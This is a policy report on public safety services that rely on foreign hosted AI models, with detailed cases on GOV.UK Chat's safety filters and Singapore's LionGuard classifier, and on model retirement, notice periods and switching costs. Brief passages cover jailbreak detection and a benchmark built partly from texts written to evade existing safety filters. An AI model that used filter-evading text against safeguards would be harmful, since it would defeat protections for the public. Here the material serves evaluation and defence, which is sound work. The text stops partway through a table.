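# Public safety systems that depend on a foreign company's AI model

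## What it means for a public safety service to depend on a hosted model

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its vendor's or a cloud company's computers and that customers use over the internet. Governments have begun to build public safety services on such models. Some of these services screen what government chatbots tell the public, and others search government software for security flaws. Similar tools help dispatchers sort emergency calls. The vendor is often a foreign company, so the government that relies on the model does not own it and has no legal power to keep it running.

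Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres in the United States were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals and includes centres that were only considering AI. Respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### What happens when a program calls an endpoint

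A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers. A customer's program sends input to a network address, called an endpoint, and receives the model's output in return. The output may be a written answer, a score (such as the likelihood that a message contains a threat), or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so other programs can compare texts by doing arithmetic on their embeddings.

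GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses several of these outputs to answer a single question. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes the steps. When a person types a question into the GOV.UK phone app, the government's own program checks it for anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. Otherwise it stores the question and sends it to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models, through Amazon's Irish region. There an Amazon model called Titan turns the question into an embedding. The program uses the embedding to search an index of roughly 700,000 passages from GOV.UK, then sends the closest matches and the question to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the US company Anthropic. Claude returns an answer as text.

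Before the person sees that answer, it has to pass a safety filter, a program that checks text going into or out of an AI system and flags or blocks what is harmful. In GOV.UK Chat this filter is "another call to the LLM" (a large language model, here Claude), according to the engineers' manual, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The program sends the draft answer back to the model with a list of rules, and the model replies either "False", or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules the answer broke. Another call checks the user's question for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into a harmful reply, and another sorts questions by type. With this design, one question can trigger five calls to models.

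Amazon runs these models inside an account that the Government Digital Service controls, which limits who can read the data. But the agency does not control the model itself and cannot copy Claude out of Bedrock to run it somewhere else.

### Who holds the weights

The agency cannot run the model itself because it lacks the weights, the numbers set during training that define the model. Claude is a closed model, meaning Anthropic keeps the weights and customers can only use it as a service. A government can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware, under a licence. It then has to provide the computers, electricity and staff, but no company can stop the model by switching off an endpoint.

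Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls this the difference between renting and owning. He told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that a customer who rents "can absolutely just have access revoked". This is technically correct, though Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, because Cohere sells models that customers run in their own data centres, some with no internet connection, where the company cannot withdraw them.

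Customers of a closed model can get a weaker kind of stability from a pinned version, a dated model name that the vendor says will keep serving the same model. GOV.UK Chat's record gives such a name, which includes the date 14 May 2025. A pinned version works until its announced retirement date, after which requests to it fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired this one on its own platforms on 15 June 2026, although Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock.

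### Public safety uses and their vendors

In this report, public safety infrastructure means the systems that a public body, or a company running an essential network, uses to prevent, detect or respond to harm to people. The four most important kinds are filters on government chatbots, triage of emergency calls, police evidence and analysis, and national cyber defence.

GOV.UK Chat is relevant here for its filters, although the chatbot itself explains government guidance and is hardly a public safety service. The filters stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that users made during two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government has since opened the chatbot to everyone who signs in to the app, which had 563,000 registered users at the time, as Civil Service World reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.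 Britain deploys the chatbot using an American vendor. Singapore has a similar arrangement with *LionGuard 2* (2025), a government filter that uses embeddings from the US company OpenAI.

The best-documented case in emergency call triage, the sorting of calls by urgency, is the Seattle Fire Department's use of software from Corti, a Danish company. The software analyses every 911 medical call to the department (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). When it flags a call as suitable for a nurse line in Texas, a message prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller there instead of sending an ambulance right away. The dispatcher decides, and the department says it does not penalise anyone who ignores a prompt. Live prompts began in December 2023, without notice to callers. The department counted a 32% rise in transfers to the nurse line, while a Corti news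 release had put the rise at 50%. Seattle could lose access to a hosted endpoint only if the model runs on Corti's computers, and Beekman does not report whether it runs there or on the city's.

New Orleans uses a much narrower tool. According to Tyler's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), it answers a 911 call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The vendor is Carbyne, according to a machine-written incident summary from the OECD, *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure* (2026).

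The evidence on police systems is thinner. According to Noah Williams, a software engineer and member of a campaigning group, in a report by Bick (2026), Seattle's police keep camera footage on local servers, but the US company Axon controls the cloud application that governs access to the system, including who can upload footage and when. The case is only partly comparable, because Axon is a domestic vendor and the complaint is about access software rather than an AI model. It still suggests that a police force can store its own data without controlling access to it.

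Britain has a new AI system for 101, the police's non-emergency number, which takes 20 million calls a year. About a fifth of those calls are meant for other organisations, and the system redirects them before they reach the queue. *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, the government's announcement of August 2026, names Vodafone Business as delivery partner but not the maker of the AI model. The government is also paying for AI that will transcribe emergency calls and link crime reports, and the announcement names no vendor for that either. It therefore doesn't show whether any of these systems depends on a model hosted by a foreign company.

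In cyber defence, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency scans government code for flaws with Anthropic's Mythos model, according to unnamed sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The vendor is again domestic. The British telecoms company BT is a cross-border example. It joined Anthropic's cybersecurity project, Project Glasswing, in June 2026, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). BT is not part of the government, but its network carries much of Britain's telephone traffic.

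### A test of dependence

A public safety service depends on a foreign model's endpoint if losing the endpoint would make the service fail or become unsafe, and if the time needed to bring in a substitute (*S*) is greater than the longest interruption the service can tolerate (*T*). A service that uses the model but doesn't meet both conditions is not dependent on it.

*T* depends on the work itself. *S* is harder to estimate, and few organisations seem to know theirs. In July 2026, a House of Commons committee warned about Britain's reliance on US-controlled models. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) then advised organisations to find out which of their workflows rely on a few providers, whether other models could do the work, and how long switching would take.

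*Output guardrails* (2024) records that the GOV.UK Chat team chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for its output filter in July 2024. The team later moved the filter to Claude, so a filter of this kind can change vendors. But the team moved on its own schedule, and how fast it could do so in an emergency is unknown. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) explains that the team replaced an Amazon interface that works with many vendors' models with Anthropic's own software kit, because the Amazon interface lacked some of Claude's features and handled others badly. As a result, the team would probably have more code to rewrite if it switched to another company's model.

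**A drafting assistant for police reports.** Suppose a police force uses a hosted model to turn officers' notes into draft reports, then loses access to it. Officers go back to writing the reports themselves, and some reports arrive late. The force can manage this way for days, perhaps weeks, so it does not depend on the model. It would depend on the model if it had already cut or reassigned the hours that the assistant saved and still had to meet a court's deadlines.

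If a filter that checks a benefits chatbot's answers stops replying, the effect depends on what the chatbot does next. GOV.UK Chat releases an answer only after the filter has passed it, so losing the filter should stop the answers. Engineers can also disable the chatbot, which then returns an error code, according to *GOV.UK Chat Alerts*. In either case, claimants can still search GOV.UK and read the guidance, so the wider service of informing them does not depend on the endpoint, even though the chatbot does.

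A chatbot that keeps answering without its filter is a worse case, because it stays online and becomes unsafe. This could happen if the chatbot and the filter ran on different vendors' models and only the filter's endpoint disappeared. GOV.UK Chat's team added its output filter because testers who attacked the system exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. Replacing a filter also takes time, because the agency has to measure how much harmful text the new one misses and how many legitimate answers it blocks. All of that testing counts towards *S*.

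**A triage system for emergency calls.** *T* is a matter of seconds here. No government can sign a contract in that time, let alone test another model, so the service needs a fallback ready to take over when the first system is unavailable or has become worse. Seattle's fallback is the dispatcher, who already makes every decision. If the prompts stopped, dispatchers would probably send fewer callers to the nurse line and more ambulances to minor cases, which would strain the service without stopping it. If New Orleans lost its system, some callers near a crash would wait for an operator. Neither city currently appears to depend on AI for live triage.

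Seattle could still come to depend on the hosted model. The department rebuilt its call-taking process around custom Corti software some years ago, so losing the company altogether might do more harm than losing the prompts. Its medical director has said that the next step is to turn the system on for more serious calls. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that in November 2026 experts called for the department to suspend the system until it had completed a public evaluation. They were concerned about bias, but a suspension would also show how well the dispatchers manage without the system. A call centre would depend on the endpoint completely if AI answered calls alone and the centre had cut its staff to match. It could reach that point through staffing decisions, with no change to the software.

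### Three parties and five risks

Each of these arrangements involves a deploying state, which runs the service, a vendor, which owns the model, and the vendor's home state, whose law binds the vendor. For GOV.UK Chat these are Britain, Anthropic and the United States, and for Seattle's triage they are the United States, Corti and Denmark. A cloud company may also stand between the deploying state and the vendor, as Amazon does for GOV.UK Chat. The deploying state can bargain with the vendor over notice and price, but their contract does not bind the vendor's home state.

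| Risk | What happens | Who causes it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The vendor ends the model's availability, and requests to it fail. | Vendor | Yes |
| Change of price | The vendor charges more for the same work, or charges for it in a different way. | Vendor | Usually |
| Undisclosed change | The vendor alters what runs behind an unchanged model name, and the service behaves differently. | Vendor | No |
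| Foreign legal reach over data | The home state uses its jurisdiction, the legal power to compel a company to act wherever the data is, to obtain what the service has sent. | Vendor's home state | Not always; the law may forbid the vendor to tell the customer |
| Loss of access | The home state orders the vendor to cut off foreign customers, as the US government did with Mythos in June 2026. | Vendor's home state | Little or none |

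Notice gives the deploying state time to find a substitute. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so an agency that needs 50 days to replace one can cope with a retirement even if its service tolerates no interruption. If an order took effect overnight, the same agency would be without a model for 50 days unless it already had a fallback running. After an undisclosed change, the endpoint stays up, so the agency cannot start looking for a substitute until somebody notices that the results have become worse. A substitute offers only partial protection against foreign legal reach, because it protects what the service sends from then on but the home state keeps whatever it has already obtained.

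## Singapore's LionGuard, a government safety filter built on a foreign company's model

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) makes LionGuard, a family of safety filters for government chatbots. Singaporeans often write in Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, and many switch languages within a sentence. Commercial filters miss much of the abuse written this way, so GovTech trained its own. But version 2, released in July 2025, can't check a message until an OpenAI model has processed it.

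### From a message to a score

A chatbot can run LionGuard 2 on the user's message before the language model receives it and on the reply before the user sees it. For each check, LionGuard 2 first sends the text to OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then turns those numbers into scores.

GovTech trained the classifier with the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It has 850,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up 3.2 MB, about as much as a phone photograph. According to the developers' paper, *LionGuard 2*, the classifier can process about 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second on an ordinary processor, compared with about 250 for the call to OpenAI's embedding model. OpenAI's model therefore accounts for nearly all of the processing time, and it also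 does most of the language interpretation.

The classifier scores six kinds of harm: hateful content, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. All except insults and violence have two levels of severity. For hateful content, level 1 is a discriminatory remark and level 2 is hate speech, such as a call for violence against a group. A text that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1, so the classifier produces a linked pair of probabilities:

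(*p*₁, *p*₂) = σ(Dense₂(*h*)), with *p*₁ = P(*y* > 0), *p*₂ = P(*y* > 1) and 0 ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₁ ≤ 1

Here *y* is the severity (0, 1 or 2), and *h* is what the classifier's inner layers compute from the embedding. Dense₂, the final layer, reduces *h* to two numbers, and the sigmoid function σ maps each to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a comment gets *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter marks it as discriminatory but not as hate speech. The estimated probability that the comment is at exactly level 1 is *p*₁ − *p*₂ = 0.5. The sigmoid alone doesn't keep *p*₂ below *p*₁, so the classifier has to learn that order from its examples or the program has to impose it.

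A seventh output gives a single verdict, safe or unsafe. The developers kept it because it improved accuracy, although it sometimes disagrees with the other six. In one set of Singlish texts, it labelled about 10% unsafe even though none of their category scores had reached the cut-off. An agency that blocks such a message can't cite a category as the reason.

### Training on local texts

LionGuard's categories follow Singapore's rules. The labelling instructions define hateful content as an attack based on one of eight traits, including race, religion, age and disability. The developers took these traits from the constitution and national guidelines on fair employment. Sexuality is not on the list, so an attack on someone's sexuality counts as an insult. A foreign vendor's ready-made filter would probably separate hateful content from insults differently.

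The training set has 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean online forums, 2,098 are comments that an OpenAI model rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. Three language models labelled them: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The developers chose these from six candidates because they agreed most closely with six human annotators, and discarded any text on which the three disagreed. GovTech thus relied on foreign closed models to build the filter as well as to run it, but it keeps the finished labels whatever happens to the models that produced them.

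To measure what the local comments contributed, the developers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier averaged 45.3 out of 100 when trained only on public English datasets, 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, and 81.5 when trained on both. The comments are therefore the most valuable part of the system that Singapore itself holds. GovTech has published the classifier's weights but withholds the full training set for privacy and copyright reasons.

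### Why GovTech chose OpenAI's model

The developers trained the same classifier on embeddings from six models and compared the F1 scores. In the table below, the internal test uses GovTech texts held out from training. The other two columns come from RabakBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test examples) that GovTech built for Singapore's languages.

| Embedding model | Weights | Internal test | Singlish | Tamil |
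|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Closed | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | Closed | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | Closed | 69.0 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | Open | 64.3 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| BAAI BGE-M3 | Open | 63.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, as printed | Open | 87.2 | 61.4 | 56.4 |

OpenAI's model leads by almost 24 points in Singlish. The developers suspect that its embeddings preserve finer distinctions because they are longer than those of the other models, which contain 1,024 or 1,536 numbers. OpenAI's model also let the classifier apply what it had learned from Singlish to Chinese and Malay, for which the developers had almost no separate training texts.

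The Qwen3 row is unreliable. Its scores for Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those of Cohere's older model, which looks like a copying error. Its score of 87.2 on the government's internal test is also the highest in the column, although the developers write that OpenAI's model came first. The version of *LionGuard 2* in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, has the same row. If 87.2 is correct, a model that Singapore could have run on its own computers beat OpenAI's on that test. The comparison supports OpenAI's model over the other four but doesn't show whether it was better than Qwen3.

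### How LionGuard 2 compares with other filters

The developers also ran LionGuard 2 against six commercial and open-weight filters. These are the F1 scores on RabakBench:

| Filter | Singlish | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 78.4 (or 87.8) | 87.8 (or 78.4) | 66.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported | 21.1 | not supported |
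| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 55.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 47.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |

It is unclear which of two LionGuard 2 scores is for Malay and which is for Chinese, because the paper prints them in the same order in two tables but swaps the language headings. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, reported 88% for Chinese and 78% for Malay, which is probably the correct order. LionGuard 2 ranks first in both languages either way, but Google's filter and Meta's LlamaGuard 4 did better in Tamil.

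These results probably make LionGuard 2 look better than it is, because the same team made the benchmark. According to *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the team started with comments from local forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. They then had language models write texts to fool five existing filters, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and kept the successful ones after a human check. Those texts make up 293 of the 1,341 Singlish examples. Including them makes the five filters look worse than they are, and LionGuard 2 was not one of the five. The same three language models labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data, so if they share a mistaken judgement, LionGuard 2 is scored as correct for repeating it.

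Another problem is that 76.6% of the texts in RabakBench are harmful. A filter that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 86.8, barely below LionGuard 2's Singlish score. The benchmark is therefore useful for identifying filters that miss local abuse, but of little use for measuring false alarms, which in a government chatbot leave legitimate questions unanswered. The internal test may be better evidence. If its mix of safe and harmful texts resembles that of the training data, which is 87% safe, flagging everything would score about 23, while LionGuard 2 scored 77.0 and the best outside filter 57.1.

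In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) compared their own filters with LionGuard 2 and others on texts about Southeast Asian cultures, and their largest model did best. This outside team was also testing its own product. It built its filters for eight languages, including five that GovTech did not design LionGuard 2 to handle, such as Thai and Burmese, so the result is a poor guide to LionGuard 2's accuracy in Singapore.

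GovTech also asked native speakers to write 391 difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 scored highest in Chinese and Malay but did so badly in Tamil that Microsoft's filter finished slightly ahead overall, by 74.2 to 72.7. Singapore has reason to want its own filter for Singlish, Malay and Chinese, but it might do better to add a second filter for Tamil.

### The open-weight alternative

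GovTech had also tested a filter that it could have run without OpenAI. In a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, the developers fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3-8B, an open-weight safety filter from Meta with eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. The developers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

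| System | Internal test | RabakBench, Singlish | Hardware and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings with GovTech's classifier | 82.9 | 85.8 | Ordinary processor, 60 seconds |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 89.8 | One A100 graphics processor, 16 hours |
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0, fine-tuned, with classifier | 74.1 | 67.3 | One T4 graphics processor, 3 hours |

The developers concluded that the larger model, a fine-tuned LlamaGuard, was not worth the cost, which is reasonable if only cost and accuracy matter. A government that also worries about losing access could reach a different conclusion, because no company could switch off the fine-tuned LlamaGuard, and it scored within a point of the OpenAI version on one test and four points higher on the other.

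LlamaGuard 3 scored 55.2 in Singlish without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on Singapore's own data raised that score by almost 35 points. This qualifies the developers' view that the choice of embedding model is decisive. The choice matters a great deal when the embedding model stays fixed and only the small classifier is trained, but less if a government can train the larger model too.

The pilot's published comparison covers only Singlish, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned LlamaGuard would have matched LionGuard 2 in Malay, Chinese or Tamil. An eight-billion-parameter model also needs a continuously available graphics processor to answer quickly, whereas OpenAI does the heavy computing for LionGuard 2.

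### The government service and the four versions

Government agencies get LionGuard through AI Guardian, GovTech's platform for AI safety. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) describes the platform's two main tools: Litmus, which tests applications before launch, and Sentinel, which provides safety filters for them. In May 2025, GovTech's *Sentinel* page still labelled it a proof of concept, but the filter was in use on AI Guardian by the time the LionGuard 2 paper appeared that July.

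Sentinel combines GovTech's filters with other suppliers' and serves several agencies from one system, according to GovTech's *Features & Roadmap*. GovTech has since built it into PlatformAI, which gives agencies access to approved commercial language models, Thian reported in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Agencies that could never have trained a good filter can now use one. But if the filter's embedding model failed, every agency that relied on it would have the same problem at once, although GovTech could fix it for all of them in one place.

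GovTech has released four versions of the filter:

| Version | Embedding model | Weights | Where the embedding model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 1 | A BAAI model | Open | The user's hardware |
| LionGuard 2 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Closed | OpenAI's endpoint |
| LionGuard 2.1 | Google gemini-embedding-001 | Closed | Google's endpoint |
| LionGuard 2-lite | Google EmbeddingGemma-300m | Open | The user's hardware |

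Version 1 of LionGuard used open embeddings from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), so it did not depend on a foreign endpoint. GovTech gave up that independence in version 2 for accuracy. The Singlish score rose from 58.4 to 88.1 between the two versions, but the training data and categories also changed, so the new embedding model doesn't account for the whole gain. Version 2.1 switches from one American company to another. Of the later versions, only 2-lite can run without a foreign endpoint, because Google has released the weights of its embedding model.

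GovTech's list of the version 2 releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *LionGuard 2*, gives their sizes but no test scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user loses by choosing 2-lite. It is also unclear which version government agencies now use. GovTech's demonstration page, *LionGuard*, offers code for all three versions and directs public agencies to Sentinel, but doesn't specify which version is available there. GovTech's November 2025 article refers to LionGuard 2, which could mean the OpenAI version or the whole family. The service probably still depended on a foreign endpoint when that article appeared, but it is unclear whether the endpoint was OpenAI's or Google's.

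### Why a classifier cannot read another model's embeddings

If OpenAI's model became unavailable, GovTech could not send the text to Google's model instead and pass the resulting embedding to the same classifier. An embedding is a list of coordinates, and each model develops its own coordinate system during training, so the 500th number from one model has no fixed relation to the 500th number from another.

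A made-up example with two numbers instead of 3,072 shows the problem. Suppose model A places threats near (0.9, 0.1) and harmless messages near (0.1, 0.9). A classifier trained on A could learn to flag a text whenever the first number is larger than the second. Model B separates the two groups equally well but places threats near (0.1, 0.9) and harmless messages near (0.9, 0.1). If the classifier receives B's output, it misses the threats and flags the harmless messages.

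The simplest classifiers multiply each number in the embedding *x* by a weight and add up the results, which gives the score *w · x*. If a new model only rotated the old embeddings, turning each *x* into *Rx*, the distances between texts would stay the same, but the old weights would generally give a different score, *w · Rx*. The weights *Rw* would reproduce every old score, because (*Rw*) · (*Rx*) = *w · x*. Real models differ by much more than a rotation, so developers can't calculate the new weights this way and have to train the classifier again on labelled examples.

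*Drift-Adapter* (2025) measured the damage in a search system. It stored a million news texts as embeddings from one model, then searched them with embeddings from a very different model. The search scored 0.213, where rebuilding the whole index with the new model would score 1. The experiment tested search rather than classification and used two unusually different models, so it indicates the kind of failure LionGuard would suffer but not its size.

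An engineer who mistakenly connected Google's model to the LionGuard 2 classifier would probably get meaningless scores and no error message, because the LionGuard 2 and 2.1 classifiers both appear to take 3,072 numbers as input. The same mistake with EmbeddingGemma would stop the program, because that model returns only 768 numbers. The LionGuard 2 and 2.1 classifiers each have about 849,000 parameters, and the 2-lite classifier has about 590,000 fewer. The shorter input would account for that difference if the classifier's first layer had 256 units: (3,072 − 768) × 256 = 589,824.

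The LionGuard 2 developers list this dependence among the filter's limitations. They write that any future update to the embedding model may require retraining and new tests, and that developers who need strict reproducibility may prefer open models. If the model were retired or GovTech lost access to it, GovTech would have to do the same work with less choice about when.

### What a switch costs

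Switching LionGuard to another embedding model would take little computing. GovTech would first send its 26,207 training texts to the new model. If the average text has 40 tokens and the new model is as fast as OpenAI's, this would take about 70 minutes with one text at a time, and less in batches. Training the classifier would then take under two minutes. A filter has no archive to convert, so it is easier to move than a search system such as GOV.UK Chat's, which would have to convert its whole index.

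Search systems can postpone that conversion with an adapter, a small program that translates new embeddings into the old coordinate system. *Drift-Adapter* trained one in minutes, and in a more ordinary upgrade it recovered about 99% of the search quality of a full rebuild. According to the full title of *When the Bill Falls* (2026), reusing the old index only defers a complete migration. An adapter could in principle keep the LionGuard 2 classifier working too. But an adapter learns from texts that both models have embedded, so GovTech would need to have saved OpenAI's embeddings before it lost access. GovTech would also gain little, since retraining the classifier is already quick.

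The labelled data costs far more than the computing, and Singapore has already paid for it. GovTech stores the examples as text, so it can reuse them with any embedding model. A government that bought a finished filter and kept no examples would have to collect and label thousands of texts before it could train a replacement.

GovTech would have to repeat its testing each time it switched embedding models. The LionGuard 2 developers used 17 sets of test data, including an internal set of more than 13,000 texts, and had native speakers write the difficult cases. Much of this is reusable. RabakBench has 5,364 examples in four languages, and language professionals helped to prepare and check its translations. GovTech already uses the benchmark in its *Responsible AI Bench*, which was last run in August 2026 and covers 79 language models. But people would still have to study the new filter's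 errors and decide whether they are acceptable, particularly because the new embedding model may be worse. In the original comparison, the filter scored almost 24 points lower in Singlish with the best alternative from another company.

GovTech designed Sentinel to let agencies adjust the score at which a filter acts. An agency that blocks messages above 0.7 chose that number for the old classifier, and the new one may score the same messages higher or lower. Each agency would also need to check its setting, or GovTech would have to do it for them.

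The release dates give a rough idea of how long an unhurried switch takes. Google made gemini-embedding-001 generally available on 14 July 2025 (Choi, 2025, *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*), and LionGuard 2.1 was on Hugging Face by 18 November, about four months later. The work may have taken much less time, and the public release doesn't show that the government service had switched by then.

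A chatbot that waits for the filter before it answers can tolerate an interruption of only seconds or minutes, so even a one-day switch would be too slow. By the test of dependence, LionGuard 2 depends on OpenAI's endpoint unless a replacement is already in place. GovTech's obvious candidate is 2-lite, which runs without a foreign endpoint. To serve as a fallback, it would have to be running inside Sentinel before the endpoint failed, with its accuracy measured and each agency's cut-off set.

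## Retirement of models and changes of price

When a company retires a model, all customers lose it permanently. An outage is a temporary fault that usually ends within hours, with the same model back in service. A program can handle an outage by trying again, but this doesn't help after a retirement. A cut-off removes the model only for particular customers or countries.

Vendors retire models partly to free computers for new ones, which is the reason Anthropic gives. OpenAI told customers in 2026 that it was ending a group of older models to "improve reliability and simplify model selection", according to *Deprecation notice*, a copy of its email on the company's forum. A vendor can therefore retire a model that still works perfectly for a public body.

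### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish minimum notice periods. In its lifecycle policy of May 2026, Google Cloud promises only to announce a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and doesn't specify how many days' notice it will give. The last column shows the number of days from each announcement to the retirement.

| Vendor | Published notice | Recent retirement | Notice given |
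|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
| OpenAI | As above | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Google | No fixed period | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Google | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
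| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | GPT-5, 6 February 2027 | About 18 months |

OpenAI's six-month minimum notice has an exception for safety and compliance concerns, but the company's list gives no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An agency that had planned around six months would have had three. In October 2026 a customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

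Notice policies can change as well. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model, and it gave Claude 2 users 181 days. It has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. Anthropic partly makes up for the shorter notice by publishing an earliest possible retirement date for each new model, usually a year after release. An agency that adopts Claude Fable 5.2 today knows it can keep the model until at least November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026, so Anthropic could retire it at any time with 60 days' notice.

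Google gave the least warning. On 18 September 2026 it restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and promised to keep serving them "until further notice". It gave that notice about six weeks later and shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements.

Google now routes requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and charges that model's price. It did the same with Gemini 3.7 Flash on the day it announced that model's deprecation, eight weeks after releasing it. Microsoft also upgrades ordinary deployments automatically, although customers can choose to have them stop instead. Rerouting is convenient for a drafting assistant, but it may be worse than an error for a safety filter, because the filter keeps running on a model whose mistakes the agency has not measured.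 An agency with a working fallback would do better to have requests fail.

Microsoft's policy is the easiest to plan around because the customer knows the retirement date from the start. But its schedule gives some newer models, such as GPT-5.5, only 12 months. Microsoft doesn't grant extensions and reserves the right to retire a model early if it finds a security or compliance problem.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but the model will run for another eight weeks on Azure. Google shut down an embedding model, text-embedding-004, on its developer platform in January 2026, 42 days after the formal notice, while Google Cloud planned to keep it until April 2027. An agency that misses a deadline may therefore be able to gain time by moving to the same model on another platform. The differences also confuse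 customers. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer described an email that gave a deadline of October 2025, a Google blog post that gave January 2026, and a lifecycle page that gave no date.

### The model behind LionGuard 2

OpenAI has not scheduled the retirement of text-embedding-3-large, the model that LionGuard 2 uses. The community site endoflife.date, which tracks software support, still listed it as active with no end date on 26 November 2026. Microsoft sells the same model through Azure, and its June 2026 schedule lists a retirement date of 15 April 2027 and no replacement. The schedule for Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies, lists the same date. The date could change, because Microsoft handles embedding models separately and keeps them available for longer.

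If Singapore's government service uses the model through Azure, GovTech has a little over four months to replace the model. If the service calls OpenAI directly, GovTech should have at least six months after OpenAI announces the model's retirement, which it hasn't done yet. Version 2.1 of LionGuard uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, which had no retirement date in May 2026.

In 2026 OpenAI emailed customers that it would retire text-embedding-3-small, the smaller model in the same family, later that year, then wrote again to say the first email was a mistake. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, one customer wrote that the model was part of its products and that "disruptions here are meaningful". OpenAI had already retired its first embedding models, and required users to move to a successor by 4 January 2024. Microsoft kept some of those models available until that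 June.

### The closure of Perspective API

Google is ending its Perspective API entirely, with no newer version for users to move to. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. A program sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The service was free, covered 18 languages, and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems.

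Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of service for 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and larger quotas until February 2026, so users had at least ten months to leave, more than any of the language-model vendors promises after announcing a retirement. But Jigsaw offers no direct migration support and no successor. It says it is ending the service because demand for a standalone tool has fallen and its own mission has changed.

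Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, examined what this dependence cost researchers. They found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Eighteen were critiques, and they sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested it against other detectors of toxic or hateful text | 83 |
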